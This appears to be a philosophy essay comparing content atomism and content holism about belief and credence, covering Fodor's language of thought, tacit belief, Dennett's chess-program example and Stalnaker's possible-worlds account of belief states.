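# Content atomism and content holism about belief and credence

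## What the dispute is about

Content atomism and content holism are two accounts of what must be true of a person for her to believe something. Content atomists think the sentence "she believes the tram is late" is true only if some item in her head has exactly the content that the tram is late, as a line in a notebook might. Content holists think she needs no such item, as long as her beliefs as a whole represent a world in which the tram is late. The same disagreement arises about how confident she is, since her confidence might belong to a separate state for each thing she has a view about, or to one state that covers them all.

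### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains belief as, roughly, the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Its examples are everyday ones, such as that we have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers count these as beliefs even when a person has no doubt about them and is thinking about something else.

The *content* of a belief is what it represents to be so, the condition under which it is true. Suppose a woman looks at her watch and believes that her tram is late. Her belief is true if the tram is late, and false if the tram is on time and her watch is fast. If she only feared that the tram was late, her attitude would be different but its content would be the same. Philosophers usually call this content a proposition, and sentences in different languages can express the same proposition.

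A *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries a content, as ink carries the content of a printed timetable. When someone types a 4 into cell A1 of a spreadsheet, the computer produces a vehicle, a string of code whose content is that cell A1 has the value 4.

On many accounts, a state with a content is a belief, rather than a wish or a fear, because of its *functional role*, meaning its typical causes and effects. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (1998), the philosopher Ned Block compares the belief that one will win the lottery with the desire to win it. The two have the same content, but only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari.

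A person's *belief state* is everything she believes at a time, taken as one state. The belief state of the woman at the stop includes her beliefs about the tram, the day of the week, the way home and many things she has not thought about for years.

*Credence*, finally, is degree of confidence in a proposition, usually on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If she thinks the tram is three times as likely to be late as on time, her credence that it is late is 0.75. A standard way to give this number a practical meaning is through betting. She should pay up to 75 cents, and no more, for a bet that returns a dollar if the tram is late and nothing otherwise. Someone may believe one proposition but not another in which she has higher credence. For example, a person with a ticket in a large fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and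 still treat the matter as open, while believing outright, with less confidence, that her son is at school. So an answer to the dispute about belief does not automatically apply to credence.

### Three positions

*Strict atomism* is the view that whenever someone believes that p, she has a separate mental item whose content is exactly p and which plays the functional role of a belief. But anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and it is implausible that she stores a separate item for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats strict atomism as a simplistic reading of a view whose defenders mostly want something weaker.

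*Relaxed atomism* is the weaker position. It requires a matching vehicle only for *core* beliefs, those that a person has actually stored. Her other beliefs are *tacit* and depend on the core ones. For example, she might have stored the belief that there are eight planets, but nothing with just the content that there are fewer than nine. We would still be right to ascribe the second belief to her, perhaps because she could derive it at once from something she has stored.

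*Content holism* is the view that the whole belief state is the unit that has content. A person believes that p if p is true in the world as her belief state represents it. Holists often model the state's content as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that she has not ruled out. For a holist, "she believes there are eight planets" and "she believes there are fewer than nine" are true in the same way, and neither is true because the other is.

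The philosopher David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), drew the contrast by imagining tearing up a sheet of paper. Suppose the sheet records, among other things, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne). If the sheet is covered in written sentences, one may be able to tear out a scrap with that content and nothing more. If it is a map, any scrap big enough to show Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as that the two suburbs adjoin and that a street runs along the border. Lewis thought that if the mind is map-like, "beliefs" is "a bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps. He did not object to counting the fact about Collingwood as one belief, provided it was not then treated as a separate working part with effects of its own.

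*The Bundle Theory of Belief*, by Colin McGinn, proposes an intermediate view, on which beliefs come in bundles larger than a single belief but smaller than a person's whole belief state. His belief that the goldfish in his pond are thriving, for example, comes with beliefs about how many there are, how they get on with the frogs and whether he has a garden. McGinn says people resist this idea because they tend to assume that two propositions require two beliefs. This does not follow, since one complex psychological state could have many propositions as its content. Holists can use this point to put the burden of argument on atomists, though it is not yet evidence that beliefs actually come in bundles.

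A holist can still hold that beliefs are physical. Lewis was a materialist who identified human mental states with brain states, and he called himself a robust realist about beliefs and desires, meaning whole systems of them. He took such a system to be an inner state that causes behaviour and changes in response to perception. His realism did not extend to the sentence-sized pieces that might or might not make up the system. Lewis illustrated materialism in general with a picture made of a million pixels, each light or dark. Every feature of the picture depends on how the pixels are arranged. If the picture is symmetrical, the arrangement makes it so, but no patch of pixels is specifically responsible for the symmetry. A holist can think of the woman's belief about the tram in the same way. Her brain makes it true that she has the belief, but no part of her brain need carry only that content.

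The word "need" is important here. If neuroscientists found a stored sentence for each of her beliefs, a holist could accept the discovery and still maintain that she would have believed the tram was late without the stored sentence. Atomism is more vulnerable to empirical findings. If people turned out to have no vehicles of the required kind, atomists would have to conclude either that nobody believes anything or that atomism is false.

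### The older dispute about meaning

Most of what philosophers have written about "holism" concerns a different thesis, *meaning holism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines it as the view that the meanings of our words are so interdependent that changing one changes all the others. Block applies it to the mind, as the view that a belief has its content because of its place in a web of other beliefs. Its opponents include atomists, in a different sense of the word, who think that each belief has its content independently of the rest. They also include molecularists, who think that each belief's content depends on a small part of the web (so that "chase" means *try to catch*, whatever else one thinks about chasing).

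The usual source for content holism is W. V. Quine, who wrote in 1951 that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Quine was writing about evidence, although the phrase sounds like the whole-state view of belief. An experiment supports or undermines a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and a scientist could give up any of those instead of the hypothesis. If, as the logical positivists held, the meaning of a statement is its method of confirmation, then meaning is as holistic as confirmation. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked arguments of this kind in a 1992 book. *Reference and Naturalism* (Bilgrami 1998) describes Fodor's own atomism as the claim that a creature could have one belief content and no others. On Fodor's view, a symbol in the head means *horse* because horses cause it to occur, whatever else its owner believes. This is a claim about where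 content comes from, so someone could believe that every core belief has its own vehicle and still doubt that any creature could have only one belief.

Someone can be an atomist in one dispute and a holist in the other, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief helps to show. Ani and Sanjay both accept that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too and Sanjay does not. For a meaning holist, their beliefs about salmon differ in content, if only slightly. Suppose that each of them stores a sentence to the effect that salmon are fish as a separate item, and that the sentence's content depends on all the inferences its owner would draw from it. This view combines content atomism with meaning holism, and philosophers have come close to holding it. Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field both tied the structure of inner representations to the thinker's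 own language, and the encyclopedia lists both among those whose accounts of meaning as inferential role lead to holism.

The combination fits awkwardly with reports of other people's beliefs. When Sanjay says that Ani believes salmon are fish, his words express his content, which her stored sentence does not quite match. Harman and Block have dealt with such difficulties by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, so an atomist who follows them must weaken "exactly that content" to "near enough that content". Block concedes that nobody has worked out the dimensions of similarity.

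Content holism without meaning holism is just as easy to describe. A woman and a man each find their way around using one large mental map. Only her map includes the harbour, but both show Collingwood east of Fitzroy, and neither has a part with only that content. The two people still agree on the same proposition, that Collingwood lies east of Fitzroy. If she then learns where the new library is, her map changes but her beliefs about Collingwood do not.

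Meaning holists have trouble saying as much. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, describes an extreme version of meaning holism, on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of every other thought of the same kind. It follows that two people can share one thought only if they share them all, and that nobody can acquire a new belief while keeping an old one. Ludwig argues that the thesis contradicts itself, and he doubts that anyone has seriously held it. He calls it "content holism", which makes it easy to confuse with the whole-state view. His objections, and the familiar complaint that meaning holists cannot explain how people disagree or change their minds, apply to the whole-state view only if its defender also accepts meaning holism, as some do. Robert Stalnaker, for example, models the content of belief with possible worlds and thinks he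 is committed to meaning holism as well.

The encyclopedia's entry on belief describes a conflict between meaning holism and at least one kind of stored-symbol theory, on the ground that symbols in a box can be added or removed one at a time. The conflict is real if, as Fodor held, each symbol gets its content from its own causal connection to the world. Storage alone does not create the conflict, because whether a symbol is in the box does not determine what gives it its content.

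### How the usual labels line up

"Content atomism" and "content holism" are not standard names. Ludwig complained in 1993 of "a great deal of terminological confusion" over holism, and philosophers who argue about the nature of belief mostly call themselves interpretationists, dispositionalists or representationalists. Many are also functionalists, but that label does little to separate atomists from holists, since it fits both Fodor and Daniel Dennett. An atomist can give each core belief its own functional role, while a holist can give the role to the system as a whole.

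Interpretationists think that a person has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of her assigns. For example, Heddy boards up her windows, lays in provisions and makes certain phone calls. These actions form a pattern once we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Interpretationism fits well with content holism, since the interpreter has to make sense of the person all at once. The fit is imperfect because Dennett takes having a belief to be a matter of patterns in behaviour, while Lewis wanted an inner state that causes the behaviour. Interpretationism also does not imply meaning holism. Ludwig points out that we judge any theory by its overall fit with the evidence, including theories of comets, and nobody infers that what makes something a comet depends on all the other comets.

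Dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, hold that to believe something is to have the relevant pattern of dispositions to behave, feel and think. The woman at the stop is disposed to start walking, to be surprised if the tram pulls up on time, and to conclude that she will miss her train. If a visitor from space became a tax lawyer and a football fan, we could credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines and field goals without knowing what was inside his head. Dispositionalists therefore reject atomism, but they need not be holists. One could in principle give each belief its own list of dispositions without mentioning the content of a whole state, and then atomism and holism would both be false. An objection that goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957 makes this hard to do. Someone who believes it will rain takes an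 umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. What a belief disposes a person to do depends on her other beliefs and desires, which pushes dispositionalists toward holism.

Representationalists think that believing something consists in having an inner representation of it that plays the right role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. In a recent version, *Against Dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2018) treats beliefs as relations to structured mental representations, and uses psychological generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs to determine what those relations are. Defenders of a language of thought, a system of inner symbols that combine like words, are usually representationalists too, and they are in effect relaxed atomists,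 though they don't use the term. But a single representation can represent many things at once. Someone who thinks that an inner map guides what people do is a representationalist in the broad sense, and may also be a content holist. Atomism needs the narrower claim that each core belief's content has its own representation.

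## A stored representation for each belief

Atomists need to explain what an inner item with exactly one content would be, and how having it could amount to believing something. Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field gave the best-known answer in separate papers of 1978. They proposed that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in one's head. Neither expected the sentence to be visible as writing in the brain. The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates this with recorded books in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his 1983 book on everyday psychology. The cassette tapes contain sentences, but nobody can make them out without a machine.

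### Sentences in the head

Fodor and Field divide believing into two parts, a relation to an inner representation and that representation's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses an invented verb, "believe*", for whatever relation a person has to the inner representations that serve as her beliefs. A person believes that p if and only if she believes* some representation that means that p. When the woman at the tram stop believes that her tram is late, she believes* a sentence in her head that means that her tram is late. Field liked the division because he was a materialist, and it is hard to see how a physical creature could be related to an abstract object such as a proposition. It is easier to see how a creature could have a physical inscription in its brain. Philosophers can then ask separately where the inscription gets its meaning.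 On Fodor's view, the meaning comes from the inscription's causal connections to things in the world.

The sentence might be in her head because she hopes or fears that the tram is late. For her to believe it, philosophers say, it must be in her *belief box*, a phrase that goes back to Stephen Schiffer in 1981. The phrase stands for a functional role, not a literal box in the brain. A sentence is in the box if seeing and hearing things can put it there, if she reasons from it, and if it combines with her desires to make her act. In her "desire box", the same sentence would lead her to look for ways to delay the tram. Defenders of the account leave it to psychologists to work out exactly what each role is.

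Stich illustrates the role by imagining a tiny television screen inside his skull, covered in English sentences. If it showed only Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, it would have nothing to do with his beliefs, so he supposes that it has a sentence for each thing he believes. "There is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant comes into view and disappears when the elephant leaves. Even then, if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing anything he thought or did, the sentences would be only a by-product of his beliefs. Stich therefore adds an inference device that scans the screen and writes new sentences on it. When it finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", it adds "Sven loves pasta". If someone covers up the sentence about Sven's nationality, the device no longer adds the new one. Once the sentences also guide action in the right way,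 Stich thinks we could safely say that beliefs are relations to them. This is atomism in its purest form, because someone could remove what one belief contributes to Stich's thinking by interfering with one sentence and leaving everything else alone.

Fodor's inner sentences are made of parts that recur from one sentence to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes an animal whose states have no parts. The animal goes into state alpha when P is true and into state beta when P and Q are both true, but alpha and beta have nothing in common except what they are supposed to detect. Fodor thinks that a person who believes that it is raining and the tram is late, by contrast, has a complex sentence in her head, part of which is a sentence of the same type she would have if she believed only that it was raining. Many philosophers already thought that the *proposition*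 that P and Q is made up of simpler propositions. Fodor's claim is about the mental state, and it does not follow from theirs, since a state without parts could in principle have a complex proposition as its content.

A mechanism can draw inferences from sentences without understanding anything, because the sentences have parts in a fixed arrangement. A device that finds two sentences joined by the symbol for "and" can copy out the first, whatever it is about. Logicians had shown that rules that mention only the shapes of symbols can lead from truths to further truths, and in 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could follow such rules. Fodor combined the two ideas to explain how a physical object could think reasonably. On his account, the brain responds to the form of its sentences, and because the rules are good, its transitions also make sense in terms of what the sentences mean.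 Some philosophers object that this gives meaning no role, and hold that mental computation responds to meaning as well as form.

Fodor and Field disagreed about which language the inner sentences are in. Field tentatively followed Gilbert Harman in thinking that they belong to the language the person speaks, perhaps with their grammatical structure marked. On this view, a Korean speaker has Korean sentences in her belief box. Stich points out that this leaves it unclear what to say about babies and dogs, who seem to have beliefs but speak no language. Fodor avoided the problem by proposing an innate *language of thought*, sometimes called Mentalese, which all human beings share.

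Inner sentences are attractive partly because they explain something odd about reports of belief. Suppose Bart is the president of Yale and David believes Bart is a spy. It doesn't follow that David believes the president of Yale is a spy. If beliefs were sentences on a blackboard, we would expect this, because someone can write "Bart is a spy" without writing "The president of Yale is a spy". Stich notes that the explanation is simplest if David thinks in English. If he thinks in Mentalese, atomists also have to say how the English words in a report pick out one particular Mentalese sentence.

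### What productivity and systematicity support

Fodor argued for the language of thought partly on the grounds that people can think an unlimited number of different thoughts, which philosophers call the *productivity* of thought. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to that woman's daughter, and so on. A finite brain could not contain a ready-made state for each of these thoughts, but it could contain a finite stock of inner words and rules for combining them.

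Sceptics reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so there may be no infinite capacity to explain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts that there is no direct evidence for the capacity, but offers indirect evidence. For example, people easily understand a new question like how many kilograms of citrus fruit go to Antarctic research stations each year. I think we can grant the capacity without accepting atomism.

 

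An argument about what a person can think doesn't show how many thoughts she has stored. At most, productivity shows that thoughts have reusable parts.

The argument from *systematicity*, which Fodor developed with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, does not depend on any claim about infinity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same inner words in a different order, but it would be a coincidence in the animal with states alpha and beta. Most of the evidence comes from what people can say and understand, so it does not extend to infants and animals. For them, Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that a creature that can learn that one thing bears some relation to another can also learn the reverse.

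Inference is systematic too. Anyone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and the tram is late" can make the same kind of inference with any other two sentences joined by "and". A single operation that detaches one half of a conjunction would explain this. This argument supports more than the one about John and Mary, because it concerns both the representations and the processes that operate on them.

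Representations can be productive and systematic without being sentences. Maps are systematic because a map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. They are productive because a mapmaker can represent indefinitely many landscapes by repeating and rearranging symbols. But a map need not have a part for each thing it represents, as David Lewis's torn map of Melbourne has already shown. A holist can therefore accept the arguments from productivity and systematicity and still deny that each belief has its own vehicle.

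A better argument for inner sentences over maps is that people have thoughts with a complicated logical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the belief that if Plácido Domingo does not sing, the organisers of a concert will either cancel it or have Gustavo Dudamel conduct. It is hard to see how a map could represent this belief, since the negation of a map is not a map. This is a good reason to think that people use something like sentences when they have such thoughts. But a person might compose a sentence when she needs one and not keep it afterwards, just as someone looking at a map can describe the route aloud. Supporting atomism about the beliefs she is not currently thinking about requires evidence about memory, which has to come from experiments.

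Everyday talk about belief does not settle the matter either. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a later chapter of the same book, Stich agrees that we ordinarily think of beliefs as complex states with recurring components. For example, his concept of water seems to be part of both his belief that Lake Michigan is mostly water and his desire for a glass of water. But he finds nothing in everyday psychology that requires these states to be sentences.

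### Beliefs nobody has stored

The main difficulty for atomism is that people seem to believe many things they have never considered. The blog post *zebras dont wear overcoats* (2015) illustrates this with an example it credits to Daniel Dennett in 1977. Most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, along with a million similar facts, even though they have never thought about the subject. It is implausible that their belief boxes contained a sentence about zebras and overcoats all along.

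Eric Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) challenges the strong form of representationalism that he associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum and calls "industrial-strength". Suppose that Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are probably at least three beers in the door, and that there is some cheap bottled beer in the usual place. By combining variations like these, Schwitzgebel arrives at a billion propositions, any of which she might affirm without seeming to work anything out. If she has not stored all of them, atomists need to say which ones she has stored. They could say that she stored whichever sentence she formed when she put the beer away, but she may have formed none, or several with nearly the same meaning.

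In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman observes that almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few people have a representation of this sum anywhere in their minds, conscious or unconscious. He concludes more generally that believing something does not by itself entail having an inner representation of it. He then wonders whether all beliefs might be like this, involving only an ability to respond in the right way. He is inclined to think not, but finds only weak evidence against this idea.

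### Core beliefs and what follows quickly

The usual reply is that these beliefs are tacit, and that a person tacitly believes whatever she could quickly derive from her core beliefs. For example, someone who believes there are eight planets can quickly infer that there are fewer than nine. Dennett suggested a criterion like this, and Field and William Lycan discussed the obvious complication that quickness comes in degrees. People work out 104 + 3 immediately and 104 + 38 after a moment, but most need a pencil for 104 × 38. No natural point in this series divides the answers they already believed before calculating from those they didn't.

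An atomist need not worry much about that, because "believes" may be vague. A more serious problem is that the criterion gives the wrong answer in clear cases. Suppose Nadia has stored the facts that her brother's train arrives at ten past nine tonight and that the last bus from the station leaves at nine. She learned them separately and has never put them together. At lunch a colleague asks whether her brother will catch the last bus. She immediately says no and rings him to offer a lift.

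Nadia can work out that he will miss the last bus, which leaves at nine, from the fact that he arrives at ten past, and she does so as quickly as she would get to 107. If quick derivability were enough for belief, she would already have believed that morning that he was going to miss the bus. But she had made other plans for the evening and had not offered him a lift, although she would gladly have given him one. It is much more natural to say that she had the information she needed to form the belief, and formed it at lunch. The zebra case involves no such change, because someone who hears for the first time that zebras do not wear overcoats has no plans to revise.

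The atomist could try to repair the criterion by requiring that a tacit belief follow from a single core belief. This would exclude Nadia's conclusion, which needs two, but it would also exclude many beliefs that the criterion was meant to include. The inference from there being eight planets to there being fewer than nine depends on the fact that eight is less than nine. The belief about zebras and overcoats depends on facts about zebras and about clothes, and it is not obvious which stored sentences it would follow from. "Wild animals do not wear clothes" would do, but most people have never considered that either.

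Another repair is to require that the conclusion already fit how the person plans and acts. This gives the right answers about Nadia and the zebras, but only by adopting the dispositionalist's account of belief, which makes the speed of derivation irrelevant.

### Being ready to form the representation

Some philosophers explain tacit belief by what a person would do if the subject came up. In the simplest version, Nadia's colleague tacitly believes that 104 + 3 = 107 because he would form an explicit representation of the sum if asked. Nadia is a problem for this version because she was also ready to form the right representation as soon as anyone asked. Robert Audi made the general point in 1994 when he distinguished beliefs that a person is not currently thinking about from mere dispositions to form a belief. For example, a man talking excitedly over dinner might not believe that he is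 being too loud, but realise it as soon as someone asks him.

Harman raises a different doubt, about whether the disposition must involve an inner representation. The colleague's tacit belief might be just a disposition to *say* "107". One could reply that animals and infants have beliefs they cannot put into words, so they at least must be disposed to form inner representations. Harman does not find this reply conclusive, because some philosophers and psychologists deny that creatures without language have beliefs in the full sense, and would credit them with implicit representations only on the basis of how they act.

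Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, identifies having a belief with being disposed to *use* an appropriate representation, rather than with explicitly storing one. The emphasis on use helps with Nadia's case. That morning she was not disposed to use a representation of her brother missing the bus when she planned her evening, although it would have helped her plan. But a person can use a representation that she puts together on the spot. If that is enough for belief, she does not need a stored item for each core content, and the view is less atomistic.

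Mark Crimmins proposed in 1992 that a person tacitly believes something if it is as if she had an explicit belief in it. Someone who has never considered whether zebras wear clothes still thinks and acts just as she would if she had stored a sentence on the subject. Nadia, by contrast, did not think and act as though she had stored the sentence that her brother would miss the bus. Crimmins's condition therefore handles both cases better than quick derivability does. It also gives stored sentences a smaller role than atomists originally did, since they now serve as a standard of comparison for people who lack them.

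### Denying that the rest are beliefs

An atomist can also leave the troublesome cases out of the theory. Fodor came close to this in 1987, when he discussed the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter. He restricted his theory to what he called core cases, in which a belief plays a causal part in some mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The belief about Jupiter does nothing until the question comes up, so it needs no representation before then. If someone considers the question and judges that Jupiter has no elephants, she forms a representation at that point.

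This makes the theory more defensible by changing its subject. Fodor wanted to find states, similar to what we ordinarily call beliefs, that a science of the mind could use, and he said he was not trying to reproduce the categories of everyday psychology. Such a science might well have no place for idle beliefs about Jupiter. But content atomism is a view about what makes ordinary belief ascriptions true, and "she believes there are no elephants on Jupiter" seems true of nearly everyone. If atomists say it is false because nothing in her head has that content, they must say the same about the overcoats, the sum and most of Cynthia's billion propositions. Accepting that it is true means conceding that at least some ascriptions do not need a matching vehicle.

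Schwitzgebel rejects the distinction between core and tacit beliefs, arguing in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* that it has no practical importance, does not match how people ordinarily ascribe beliefs, and has no empirical support. The first two charges would not trouble Fodor, since many real differences inside the head make no difference to ordinary conversation. The third is more damaging, because if we cannot find out whether Cynthia stored "there is beer in the fridge" or "there is lager in the fridge door", we have little reason to think there is a fact for the atomist's theory to describe.

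### The program that brings its queen out early

Dennett's best-known objection comes from his 1977 review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, and it does not depend on idle beliefs. He recalled a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who had criticised a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because anyone playing against it could count on chasing its queen around the board. But none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from the way its procedures worked together.

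Quick derivability doesn't help here, because the program contains nothing from which that advice quickly follows. An atomist also can't dismiss the case as idle, as Fodor did with the elephants, because the tendency affects game after game. In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) takes such ascriptions to motivate Dennett's view that beliefs and desires need not be inner states that help cause behaviour.

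Fodor replied that a thinker need not represent the rules she follows. The chess program represents positions on the board, and perhaps some rules for moving pieces, but it never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early. Similarly, someone who infers q from "p" and "if p then q" does not first look up a rule that permits the step. If she had to, she would need another rule for applying that one, and so on, and she would never reach a conclusion. So every theory of inner sentences has to allow for some rules that are built into how the mind works rather than represented. On Fodor's view, the program's rule about the queen is built in this way too.

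That is a good answer for logic, but some beliefs look very much like built-in rules. In *Computational Psychology* (1984), the philosopher Hugh Mellor says that he opens a tap to get water because he believes that water flows only through open taps. He does not bring this to mind each time. The belief disposes him to move from a representation of water flowing to a representation of an open tap, and Mellor holds that the disposition itself represents the generalisation. If he is right, a belief that guides his actions every day exists as a rule. Fodor would have to say either that Mellor also has a sentence about taps in his head, or that he doesn't believe what he gives as his reason for turning the tap.

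An atomist could answer that a genuine belief can be used in more ways than a rule. Mellor can wonder whether water flows only through open taps, change his mind when he finds a tap that leaks, and use the generalisation to explain plumbing to a child. He could do none of this with a rule that only took him from water to taps. But these abilities may show only that he can put the generalisation into words when he needs to, in which case he might have the belief before he has the sentence.

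Robert Cummins introduced the term *inexplicit information* in 1986 for information that a system has without representing it. For example, a repair program might test the capacitors in a circuit only after all the transistors have passed. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the transistors work, even if no symbol in its memory means that they do. The information is implicit in the point the program has reached. The surroundings can also supply such information. Directions such as "second left, third door" will get a visitor to the dentist without stating the address, because of how the streets are laid out.

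Most people would hesitate to call either of these a belief. The repair program can use what it has about the transistors only to move on to the next test, and the visitor could not find the dentist from the other end of town. By contrast, someone who believes that zebras do not wear overcoats can use that belief to answer questions, get a joke and correct a child's drawing. Cummins's cases show that a system can have information without a matching vehicle, which refutes the idea that information always needs a symbol. But tacit belief also requires that the information be available for many purposes, which is again a matter of what a person is able to do.

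### Whether relaxed atomism still differs from holism

Once atomists allow for tacit beliefs, it is harder to say what they and holists disagree about. Suppose Ana has stored the sentence "I have three cousins". Tom has stored the sentence "My cousins are Jo, Max and Bea, and I have no others", but nothing about how many that makes. Both believe that they have three cousins. According to the relaxed atomist, this is a core belief for Ana and a tacit one for Tom, so Tom has the belief without a stored representation that has just that content. The same could be true of almost any other belief. The relaxed atomist therefore agrees with the holist that a belief ascription can be true without a matching stored representation.

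She still maintains that tacit beliefs depend on core ones, each of which has its own vehicle. Harman offers the most plausible argument for this. He suggests that calling something implicit means saying that it is implicit in something else, and that our best account of implicit belief treats it as what fairly obviously follows from what a person represents explicitly. He admits that a behaviourist could reject this without logical error. A holist has an easier reply, because she can agree that tacit beliefs depend on something explicit and add that it might be a map. Everything Tom believes about the layout of his town would then depend on one large representation, rather than on items that each represent a single fact.

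Relaxed atomists could try to count maps among the core vehicles. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defends representationalism partly by pointing out that people store beliefs in a variety of formats. This makes representationalism more plausible, but it is harder for an atomist to use the same defense. If the core vehicles include maps that each represent thousands of facts, those maps don't have exactly the contents of the beliefs we ascribe, and the holist is right about those beliefs.

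The two views still suggest different things about how people update their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief compares two ways of learning that a mountain is 20 kilometres north of a river, not 15. On a map, moving the mountain also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to the oasis. For someone who stores sentences, correcting one leaves the others unchanged unless she makes the necessary inferences. If people store sentences separately, we would expect to find people like Nadia, who knew about the train and the bus but had not put the two facts together. Her case is awkward for a holist who models her whole belief state as one set of possible worlds, because her brother misses the bus in every world where both of those facts are true.

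Relaxed atomism also remains vulnerable to the discovery that people don't store a separate representation for each core belief. If everything a woman knew about Melbourne turned out to come from a single inner map, a relaxed atomist would have to deny that she believed Collingwood was east of Fitzroy, because she would have no core belief from which this one followed. That denial would be hard to defend if strangers had found their way by following her directions.

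## One belief state with one content

Holists who compare the mind to a map usually borrow the image from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1929 described a belief as a "map by which we steer". He was partly trying to explain why some beliefs cannot be maps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he was thinking of unlimited generalisations, such as that all men are mortal. A map of every case would be infinite, and nobody could take it in or steer by it. Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality* therefore treats these beliefs as rules for judging. Someone who believes that all men are mortal will regard any man she meets as mortal. Hugh Mellor's belief that water flows only through open taps has much the same form.

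Ramsey described a single belief as a map by which we steer. David Lewis later applied the phrase to all of a person's beliefs together, which turned it into a holist slogan. The slogan conflates an idea about what a belief state represents with one about how the brain stores it. Robert Stalnaker developed the first idea, and his version does not depend on maps.

### The worlds a person leaves open

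In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) rejects what he calls the linguistic approach to mental representation, which models thoughts on sentences. He starts from the alternatives that a person distinguishes. Her belief state is the set of possible worlds she has not ruled out, and she believes that p when p is true in every world in the set. The blog post *Content as Possible Worlds* (2008) quotes his conclusion that individual beliefs are "properties of such a belief state". They resemble facts about a person's height. A woman who is 1.70 metres tall is also under 1.80 metres and under 1.90 metres, but these facts do not each need a separate part of her body to make them true.

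To see how the rule works, suppose a woman wakes up and hears rain on the roof. Her flatmate has gone out without a coat, which he does in the rain only if he can take the tram or sit in the café downstairs. She concludes that the trams are running or the café is open, but she has no idea which. Three yes-or-no questions (is it raining, are the trams running, is the café open) have eight possible combinations of answers, and she has ruled out five.

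| World | Rain | Trams running | Café open | Does she leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Strictly speaking, each row stands for a huge class of worlds, because a complete world also settles every other fact, such as how many pigeons are in the street.

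A proposition is any set of these worlds. Each of the eight can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁸, or 256, propositions. She believes the ones that include worlds 1, 2 and 3. It makes no difference which of the other five worlds they include, so she believes 2⁵, or 32, of them. "It is raining" is one of the 32, because it is true in worlds 1 to 4. "The trams are running or the café is open" is another, but "The trams are running" is not, because it is false in world 3, which she leaves open. She disbelieves the 32 propositions that are true in none of her three worlds, and she has no view about the remaining 192.

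An atomist could say that she has stored two sentences, "It is raining" and "The trams are running or the café is open", and that her other thirty beliefs follow from these. But she could equally have stored "It is raining" and "If the café is closed, the trams are running", which leave open the same three worlds. An atomist thinks there is a fact about which sentences she stored, and that this fact makes some of her 32 beliefs more basic than the others. A holist thinks one state makes all 32 ascriptions true in the same way.

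Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 worlds, and the number of propositions has 309 digits. Someone who had answered all ten questions would believe half of those propositions. She could not store each one separately, but ten stored answers would determine them all, so an atomist who accepts tacit beliefs need not worry about their number.

Learning something removes worlds from the state. If the woman sees a tram go by, she rules out world 3, and the number of propositions she believes doubles to 64. If she finds instead that the café is closed, only world 2 remains, so she now believes that the trams are running. In the model, she doesn't draw this conclusion in a separate step, so she cannot fail to draw it. This makes Nadia's case, with the train and the last bus, awkward for holists.

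Lewis thought that sets of worlds could not capture everything a person believes. The woman might know the whole history of her city, including when every tram runs today, and still not know whether it is now ten past eight or twenty past. She lacks information about where *she* is in that history. Lewis therefore took the content of belief to be a property that someone ascribes to herself, such as being located at lunchtime. This also covers beliefs about the world at large, since anyone can ascribe to herself the property of living in a world where square pegs do not fit round holes. In effect, the holist replaces the list of open worlds with a list of open positions within worlds and otherwise keeps the same rule for belief.

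### Beliefs held by default

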